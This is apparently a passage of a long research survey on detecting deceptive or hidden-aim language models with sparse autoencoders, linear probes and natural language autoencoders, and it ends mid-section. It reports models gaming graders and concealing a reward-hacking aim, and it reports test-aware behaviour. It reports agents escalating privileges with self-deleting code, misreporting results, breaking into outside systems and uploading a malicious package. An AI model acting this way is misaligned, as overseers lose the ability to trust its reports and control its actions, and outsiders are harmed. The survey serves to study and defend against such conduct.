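In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) tried to measure the distance between what a model internally represents as true and what it outputs. They tested small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on questions where the user confidently suggests a wrong answer. The model had to write a few sentences of explanation and end with a fixed line stating whether the user was correct. Agreeing counted as sycophancy, which is not necessarily strategic deception.

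The method starts by finding a "truth direction". Shiromani and colleagues asked each model neutrally whether true and false claims were correct, and trained a classifier on the SAE features to tell the two apart. Its weights give a direction v. They then calculated two scores for each question:

T = v · z_neutral

F = v · z_explanation

Here z_neutral is the feature code at the end of the neutral question about the true answer, and z_explanation is the average code over everything the model writes under pressure. Both codes and scores are rescaled to make them comparable. The hypocrisy gap is

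H = T − F

If T is 1.2 and F is −0.8, for example, the gap H is 2.0. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model knows the answer but explains it away to please the user.

The gap detected sycophantic answers with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.73, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for a score based on how likely the model was to give each verdict before it wrote anything. The gap's AUROCs were similar, at 0.55 to 0.74, on questions where the classifier indicated that the model knew the truth.

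An appendix gives the scores for T and F separately, and these change the picture. Since H subtracts F, the fair comparison is with F reversed:

| Model | H | T alone | F alone, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

On two of the three models, the explanation score alone does slightly better than the gap, so including the measure of internal belief, which was the point of the method, makes detection worse. The explanation score also averages over the final line, where the model states the verdict that the test is trying to predict, so some of the signal may come from the features of that line. The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 51 to 400 usable answers per model.

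Shiromani and colleagues got much higher scores, 0.96 and 0.94, by fine-tuning existing SAEs for two 7-billion-parameter models on the sycophancy data. SAEs trained from scratch on the task scored only about 0.53 on the same benchmark. The fine-tuning compares a model's codes for the neutral question and for the explanation under pressure, and the formula as printed penalises overlap between them. The team warns that the result may not carry over to other tasks and that they did not try to keep the features meaningful to people. The fine-tuned SAE is therefore a specialised classifier that lacks the readable features that made SAEs attractive for finding unknown plans.

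### Whether changing a feature stops the lie

DeLeeuw and colleagues tested whether SAE features cause lying, using Llama 3.3 70B and a Goodfire SAE in a version of their game about snails and slugs. They turned more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment fully down or fully up. The model, secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail even with the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at either extreme. Suppressing a banana feature with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least one ordinary topic.

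No feature with a deception label reliably stopped the lies, but changing a few features did affect what the model wrote. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilt-ridden admissions that sounded like public apologies. A feature for people falling for tricks could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

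A failure like this doesn't prove that the features play no part. Suppose three features each push towards the lie with strength 1, and the model lies whenever the total is above 0.5. Removing one feature leaves a total of 2 and removing two leaves 1, so the model stops lying only when all three are removed. The exception with three features fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that a damaged model can't play the game properly. And if a feature was already inactive during the lie, setting it to zero changes nothing.

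Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had similar trouble when they steered impostors with their best features, which did carry a signal. They tried several strengths. With weak steering the impostors played as before, and with strong steering they produced nonsense, including the phrase "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". They ran the tests manually and don't report how often each outcome occurred.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, a paper mainly about whether models claim to be conscious. They too steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire features, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. They changed two to four deception and roleplay features together and gave the model TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44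 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Scores were higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

The result is consistent across subjects. Berg and colleagues also saw little change in the model's willingness to write violent or otherwise prohibited text, so they had not simply switched off its safety training. But they don't report a score without steering, so the gap could come entirely from amplification making the answers worse, in which case suppressing the features would not have made the model more truthful.

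Repeating a misconception is also different from lying. In the *Among Us* study, classifiers trained on pretended dishonesty did not work on plain TruthfulQA answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because the model isn't trying to be dishonest when it gives those answers. Features that shift such answers might have little effect on a model explicitly told to win.

The definition of deception also matters for the secrecy features in Qwen3-4B. Suppressing these features made the model reveal its secret every time, but Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of a user's explicit instructions. Their success and the failure in the snail game therefore concern quite different behaviours.

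Research on ordinary mistakes has found the same gap between features that predict a behaviour and features that cause it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) searched eight datasets for SAE features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Many of the features it found were entangled with the format, the topic or the structure of the answer choices. It also tested separately whether steering changed the model's preferences and whether steering corrected the errors. Steering can move a model away from its answer without moving it towards the right one, and the same could happen with a lie.

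### Lies on request and honesty kept up for later

In these experiments, choosing features by example worked better than choosing them by label. Contrasting honest and dishonest answers led to two features that worked in a new game, while searching feature labels for the word "deception" turned up mostly inactive ones. The models, SAEs and games differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the result weakens one of the main reasons for using SAEs, which is that they learn features without labelled examples. If overseers need examples of deception to find the right features, they face the same shortage of examples as with a linear probe.

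In most of the available examples, the models lied because a prompt told them to win, gave them the role of impostor, or instructed them to persuade a user of something false. A feature that tracks the instruction, the role or the willingness to comply could therefore look like a lie detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that nearly all the earlier probes it tried scored below chance on a test of whether they could distinguish lying from compliance.

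A more basic difference is that a model planning a treacherous turn might not be lying when overseers examine it. The closest situation in these studies is an impostor who behaves well early in the game to gain trust. A feature that distinguished this impostor from a crewmate behaving the same way would be more useful for detecting a treacherous turn than one that caught every lie, as long as it didn't depend on the words "You are an Impostor" in the prompt.

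For part of such a test, overseers could compare the 1,673 true statements by werewolves and their allies in *Telling FIBS* with true statements by villagers. But those prompts also state each player's role. Removing the role from the prompt requires a model that acquired its hidden aim in training, like the one in the concealment experiment. The 43 features found in that experiment did not indicate the model's aim unless the reply was hiding it.

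## Audits that used sparse autoencoders to look for hidden aims

The Llama model in the concealment experiment is an open version of one that Anthropic had built for a harder test, in which researchers had no pairs of concealing and confessing replies to compare. They received a model with something wrong with it and had to work out its aim. The builders knew the answer, so the test and its follow-ups are a rare chance to check whether features can reveal an abstract aim.

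### A model trained to please its grader

When developers train a chatbot, they usually score its answers with a reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that understood those mistakes could exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one group of researchers deliberately trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette.

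Haiku first learned about these errors from text that another model had written. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text described a fictional paper in which a research group at the University of Oxford listed 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some were harmless, like the chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the 52 in its replies.

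The model also exploited the other five, which it had only seen described in text. The 52 behaviours are linked only by the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so its use of these five is good evidence that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits.

At first, the model readily admitted to seeking high scores. The researchers then trained it to stop doing so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. After this training, when asked why there was chocolate in the sushi, for example, it gave a vague reply about depth of flavour.

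This model is easier to catch than one planning a treacherous turn would be, because it acts on its aim whenever one of the 52 errors applies. An auditor who chats with it for long enough will notice something odd.

### Four teams, three correct answers

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After an open-ended search, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours, then had to explain its cause and list whatever else the model did for the same reason.

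The three teams that could search a sample of the training data gave the correct answer. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of safety papers, adds that two of the successful teams could use SAEs and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The third succeeded without them. On these results, access to the data mattered more than access to features, though Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

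The fastest team used an SAE and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of them responded most strongly to training documents about errors in reward models. Once a team had found those documents, it could read the list of 52 errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

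This astonished the researchers at first, because they seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. Then they noticed that the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They tried the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The search found the incriminating documents just as well, without using the model's activations.

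Semantic search did fail in another case, where a model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. An auditor who uses the recipe as the query just gets more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias as well as the ones for cooking. Turning the bias features on and off showed that they were responsible for the chocolate. This is much closer to what a detector of treacherous turns would have to do, because the reason for the chocolate was visible inside the model even though the reply was about eggs and nobody had mentioned reward models.

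Auditors could also uncover the hidden aim without an SAE. They started the model's answer with a fake private scratchpad that broke off at "I should remember not to mention", and the model sometimes continued by saying it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Anthropic also had the model write both sides of a conversation. When it wrote as the user, a role its secrecy training had not covered, it asked a question directly about its own motive. A model that was good at scheming would presumably not reveal its aim so easily.

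### A dictionary that never saw the documents

Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced them with AI agents that chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

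The pooled figure is low for so many agents. If runs succeeded or failed independently, a group of only four would contain at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). So either the runs tended to fail together, or the pooling step sometimes missed the right answer.

Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning the game. The researchers had used the same game while developing the agents, so the agents may score lower on a model that is new to both them and the researchers.

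Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more important result from the same project. Agents could succeed when their SAE was trained on the same data as the model, including the planted documents. They failed when the SAE was trained on a corpus without those documents, even though the hidden aim was equally present in both cases.

This suggests that the SAE may have been working as a complicated search engine for documents that somebody already had, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an unknown plan. If a model developed an aim against its overseers on its own, by generalising from many separate pieces of training, there might be no document that states the aim and no feature that represents it.

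In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their own test on the same kind of model. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. An NLA turns an activation into a written description and checks the description by rebuilding the activation from it. Both tools use activations from the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias.

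The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it did not know about the 2025 game. To win, the agent's report had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list its odd habits. The report could do this, for instance, by naming the Oxford study or citing internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour that way. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had marked 22 of them by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the grades agreed.

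| Training data the agent could search | Adding the SAE | Adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Agents could find the root cause |
| All of it | No reliable gain | Higher success rate |
| Only the first stage, with the planted documents | No reliable gain | No gain, since search alone worked well |

Strangely, agents did better with only the first stage of the data than with all of it. They seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from later training stages, so they mostly searched the later data when they had it. When they had only the first stage, they searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

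The SAE evidence is more informative than the success rates. The agents' reports cited features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none of the SAE evidence pointed to reward-model bias itself. An auditor who relied on those features would have a list of quirks without knowing that they were related.

### Where the aim was lost

When a detector finds nothing, usually nobody can tell why, but for this model there are fewer possible explanations. Its makers know the aim, and the five errors it was not trained to make show that the aim shapes its behaviour beyond its trained habits. Earlier work had found reward-model-bias features in the model at the layer in question, and the omelette experiment had shown that such features affect what it writes. So the first stage of the detector, which requires the aim to leave a trace in the activations, very probably succeeded.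 The second stage failed because the SAE, which was trained on ordinary text, split the activations into features that represented chocolate but not the model's reason for adding it.

That fits with how dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, since ordinary text often includes recipes but rarely mentions systematic errors in reward models. This experiment is the most direct evidence that a dictionary can miss an abstract aim while still capturing its concrete effects.

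This is still a single model, and it learned its aim from a small, distinctive set of documents. Anthropic doubts that a subset of the data will explain real faults. An aim that a model picks up gradually could be harder to find, since nothing in the data states it. But it could conceivably be easier to find if it affects so much of the model's work that even generic text gives an SAE enough examples to learn from.

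The choice of layer matters too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but no longer mentioned reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers. A general aim may therefore be readable at some layers but not others, and an auditor who doesn't know the aim has no obvious way to choose a layer. The comparison between the two tools used one main layer, so an SAE at another layer might have done better.

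The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE, which was trained only on generic text. The NLA's two halves began as copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, so its weights already held some knowledge of them. Auditors of a production model could also start from copies of it, so the result still shows which tool is more useful to an auditor in this game. But when the NLA's description names the Oxford study, that detail could come partly from the NLA's weights and not entirely from the activation being described.

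NLAs helped agents connect a habit they had already seen with the idea behind it, but did not help them find noticeably more of the individual habits. The new success rates are not comparable with the earlier 13% because the auditor and the software around it had changed since 2025.

A method that uses neither features nor activations has also recovered part of the pattern. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks at how fine-tuning changed the scores a model gives to possible next words, and lists the words that gained most. On Spanish text, the list included colour words, which matches one of the five biases that the model had only read about (reward models supposedly rate Spanish replies higher when they contain colour words). On mathematics problems, the method pointed to a bias towards writing probabilities as odds. Several of the top words were "AI", which the paper takes as a sign of the common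 theme of reward-model bias. This is weak evidence, because the word would also fit many other things a chatbot might have learned to talk about.

### Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

The evidence on released models is mostly in system cards, the long safety reports that developers publish alongside a new model. Auditors can see which features are active and what happens when they change those features, but they have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

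The best-known case concerns evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic compared the model's features during training and found that some had grown stronger, including features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety". These features were active when the model read a series of emails written to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned far less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

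Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the effects in scenarios built as traps and in longer conversations with an auditor. They suggest that some of the model's good conduct in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested, which is what Bostrom warned about in describing the treacherous turn.

Suppressing the features for suspicious content and AI safety could make a model behave worse even if its good behavior did not depend on believing it was being tested. The first feature may also help the model treat a strange email with care, and the second may carry part of what it knows about how it ought to behave. To separate these explanations, researchers would want to suppress the model's belief that it is being tested without reducing its caution.

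Later work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, came closer to that. For this part, Anthropic steered the model with directions taken from pairs of matched prompts, not with SAE features. In one pair, for example, an agent realises that it is in a test in one prompt but not in the other. As a control, Anthropic also steered with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

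Suppressing the test-related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately raised its rate of misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without it.

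By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

### Explaining an act already noticed

The system card for Mythos Preview contains the richest published set of SAE findings on a commercial model. The SAE was applied to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The cases come from early versions of the model. In most of them, Anthropic started from a transcript in which the model had visibly done something wrong, then looked at the features to find out why.

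In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that number without saying where it came from. It also widened its reported margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

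No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation then became active while the model was choosing the margin of error.

This is strategic deception, and features with fitting labels were active when it happened. But the model also wrote down its reasoning, including what would look plausible, so anyone reading the transcript could have caught it. It is more informative that no relevant features were active during the search, because the text alone doesn't settle whether the model was deliberately looking for the answer. This is still only moderate evidence that it wasn't, because the autoencoder's dictionary may lack the relevant feature.

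The features were more informative in a second case. The model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, a plausible reason that a reviewer might have accepted. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that set off the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up. Here too the text contained a hint, since the model had earlier called its own approach "sneaky".

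A third case shows why such labels should be interpreted carefully. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model wrote that the filter was right to block it, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. While it wrote this, features labelled as evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned none of these.

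According to an NLA's descriptions, the model regarded the task as legitimate and thought it was right to leave the decision to the user. Anthropic concludes that the features, which an overseer might take for a confession, tracked that the model was getting round a check and did not show that it thought this was wrong. An auditor looking for a hidden aim needs to know whether the model thought it was doing wrong, and much the same features would presumably activate either way.

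In another session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!", and the model searched the memory of a running program for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout. Steering that feature down made the model stick to ordinary methods. Steering it up also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and declined to continue.

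Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and its badness. At low levels it may lead the model to consider the act, and at high levels it may trigger a refusal. If that is right, a higher reading does not always mean greater danger, and an alarm set to go off at the highest levels could flag some cases where the model was about to refuse.

OpenAI uses features in a similar way. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) start from known bad answers and look for the features that contributed to them. Their team had earlier compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the features whose activity changed most. Both approaches require someone to have already noticed the problem.

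Explanations found this way can also be less useful than they seem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours of language models and tested explanations for them by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

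### Finding an act nobody suspected

To detect a treacherous turn, investigators need to work in the opposite order, using features to flag suspicious transcripts before anyone reads them. Anthropic tried this during the training of Mythos Preview, at a scale it had not attempted before.

The audit began with a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated process built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. Researchers added other features from earlier investigations. They then sampled transcripts at intervals during training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a reference set.

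One feature with this threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Fifty independent features would together flag about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the flags still need sorting. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the worst of what was left.

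The process turned up misconduct. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had a task to do in a web browser and decided that its tools weren't good enough. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly, while features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active.

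In a third episode, the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this, although a reader of the transcript might easily have seen only a sensible workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode would teach the model to go ahead with things it internally represents as wrong.

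This is the strongest published evidence that SAE features can point people to behaviour they weren't already looking at. But the system card presents only a few examples out of many, and gives no estimate of how much misconduct the features missed or how much of it a model reading the same transcripts would have found. The process also depended on a list of concepts, with examples of each, drawn up in advance. It found new instances of known kinds of misbehaviour, but it could miss a hidden aim unlike anything on the list.

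The depth of the SAE may also matter. In the model that had learned to please its grader, a tool applied two-thirds of the way through the layers found individual biases but not the idea connecting them. The Mythos Preview SAE sits at about the same relative depth. Other models may well represent such ideas at different depths, but a tool at this depth might be better at detecting individual suspicious acts than the aim they share.

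A wider search is hard in practice because there are so many feature activations to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes studying transcripts with SAE features as unwieldy. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for features that concern syntax or particular words. With 50 active features per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens gives 50,000 feature activations to interpret, whereas an SAE trained on the model's activations averaged over the whole reply would give 50.

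Averaging seems to help with abstract content. When asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, a small Qwen model wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a reply 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right reply out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the averaged features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones. Auditors using averaged features would therefore lose detail to get the gist. The team calls these results preliminary.

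Sparse autoencoder features played no part in uncovering the most serious incidents of 2026. During hacking exercises, four Claude models broke into real outside systems that a faulty set-up had left accessible. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. In its September assessment, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

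AI agents found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth turned up in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider scan then checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed any. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. These searches looked through text for an outward sign, and they worked because the researchers knew by then what they were looking for.

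Anthropic afterwards used interpretability to help determine whether Mythos 5 believed its repeated statements that the internet around it was simulated. The primary tools named in the assessment include NLAs and a method that compares an activation with the typical activation before a given word, but not SAEs. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, the NLA's description suggested that they were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive by itself and only weak evidence of hidden doubts.

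One of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident for a related reason. It read the model's reasoning along with its actions, treated the claim about a simulation as true, and flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half, a larger improvement than reading activations has yet been shown to provide in this case.

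As far as Anthropic can tell, none of the four models was pursuing a hidden aim. Each was recklessly trying to finish its assigned exercise, so a detector that responded only to hidden aims would not have flagged any of them.

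## What probes and text-producing readers add

Overseers can read a model's activations without sparse autoencoders. Some developers already run linear probes in their products, and Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with a tool that describes activations in words. How useful these methods are for detecting a treacherous turn depends partly on whether they pick up abstract structure that an SAE loses, and whether they can do so before anyone knows what to look for.

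### One direction for one question

A linear probe turns an activation into a single number:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in w and x and adding the results. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%. To train a lie probe, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest statements, label each one, and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

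An SAE is trained without labels to reconstruct the whole activation, while a probe is trained only to predict a label, so the probe can use a faint pattern that an SAE would drop. Suppose lying always shifts a model's activation by +0.05 along each of 400 directions. An SAE with one feature per direction and the penalty from the earlier example (λ = 0.4) sets every reading below 0.2 to zero, so it records nothing. A probe that gives each direction a weight of 0.05 gets a total of 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, which equals the strength of the cue word "wait" in that example.

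The shift has to be the same every time, though. In the theorem by Ma and colleagues, the spread-out part varied randomly around zero, so a linear probe's output on it would also average zero.

A probe is also trained to detect only a specific property, so there is no reason to expect one trained on lies to respond to a schemer that is doing honest work. It may also learn other differences between the lying and honest examples, such as their length or tone.

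*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, is the earlier benchmark for deception probes, and it also found that probes did better than SAE features. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on simple contrasting instructions can do well but fail in some straightforward cases, including false alarms on honest answers. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032. The gain was 0.108 when a probe was matched to each kind with hindsight, but overseers waiting for a treacherous turn would not know in advance which kind to expect.

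### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods recognise prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, even when the prompt is of an unfamiliar kind. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because they thought a classifier using a few meaningful features would be less likely than a probe to rely on accidents of the training data.

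The researchers made the task harder with jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into complying with a harmful request. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous text contains. Some of these disguises appeared in the training data, and others only in the 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts, which also came from different datasets.

A linear probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A group of about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

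One of their checks suggests that the SAE discarded information that probes need mainly on unfamiliar prompts. They trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, these probes had an AUROC about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues don't know why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have lacked the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the second explanation is plausible. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE types they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

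The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which also made the linear probe more reliable. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success at finding such flaws with simpler methods.

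Smith and colleagues then made basic SAE research a lower priority. They considered this result too weak to justify the change on its own, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs to classify text, steer models or remove knowledge. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

The comparison may overstate how well probes would detect treachery. Training teaches a chatbot to notice harmful intent in a prompt because the chatbot has to decide whether to refuse, but nobody trains a model to mark its own hidden plans as clearly.

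### Probes trained on 163,000 transcripts

More data and more complex probes have since improved results on deception. For *Telling FIBS*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply, so the same conversation can supply both honest and dishonest examples. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

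Researchers using a probe often add a question to the transcript and fill in each possible answer in turn. For an agent, the question might be whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for, and "No" would be the lie. If the probe scores 0.8 for "No" and 0.3 for "Yes", the result is the difference, 0.5. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out.

Each agent in the probe tests had a harmless main task. In some runs, its instructions also included a hidden side task that its user had not requested. The best probes detected sabotage steps with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The strongest AI monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

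The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. On Kimi K3 itself, a set of linear probes scored 0.89, while two designs that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98. One of those designs also measures how activations vary together across tokens, so it could in principle detect a pattern that has no fixed direction.

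The probes had some advantage over the monitors, which could not see the agent's system prompt. The probes read activations from a model that had processed all its instructions, so they could have responded partly to the order to sabotage. The test limits this problem by counting every step before the agent starts the side task as harmless, so a probe that tracked only the order would raise false alarms on those steps. Additional monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse because the providers blocked many of the requests.

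If false alarms occurred independently on 1% of steps, an honest agent that takes 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers also set the thresholds on the test data, so the false alarm rate could be higher in use.

Because the earlier steps are counted as harmless, a probe that detected a plan for a treacherous turn before the agent acted on it would score lower. The high scores therefore show that probes can catch sabotage once it starts, which would still be useful if overseers could stop the agent in time.

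The training data is mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception*, a fully synthetic dataset of realistic agent tasks from several domains. Researchers can use it to train new probes and test how the earlier ones perform as models grow. *Telling FIBS* suggests that probes are also promising for code, citing work on detecting reward hacking that includes Goodfire's *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, September 2026).

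### The same denial from two models

When two models give the same answer and only one is lying, a text monitor can't tell which. FAR.AI tested this with eight model organisms, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have.

Probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. For two others, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83. For the eighth, which was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model may not believe it has the goal.

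A much simpler method did about as well. It appends the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, without reading any activations. Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. A capable schemer might learn to control those probabilities. A probe might then be harder to fool, but this test can't show whether it would be.

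The UK AI Security Institute had reported a less favourable result in June. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) checked that its 13 model organisms believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors that had worked on lies told on request did much worse on these models. The paper concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. FAR.AI's probes did much better on seven organisms from the same project, so better training probably helps. However, FAR.AI kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the model's written reasoning, which may have removed the harder cases.

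The eighth organism, which FAR.AI built itself and which is separate from the mathematics model, comes closest to a treacherous turn. When its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt identifies a free user, it behaves like the original model.

The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, no more than the false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that each prompt brings out a different persona, and that the persona shown to free users may not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe accurately reflects what the model believes at that moment. But an overseer who tests a model only in the harmless condition would learn nothing about the other condition.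 The toy disposition that outputs zero until its trigger appears poses the same difficulty.

### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need anyone to choose a question in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

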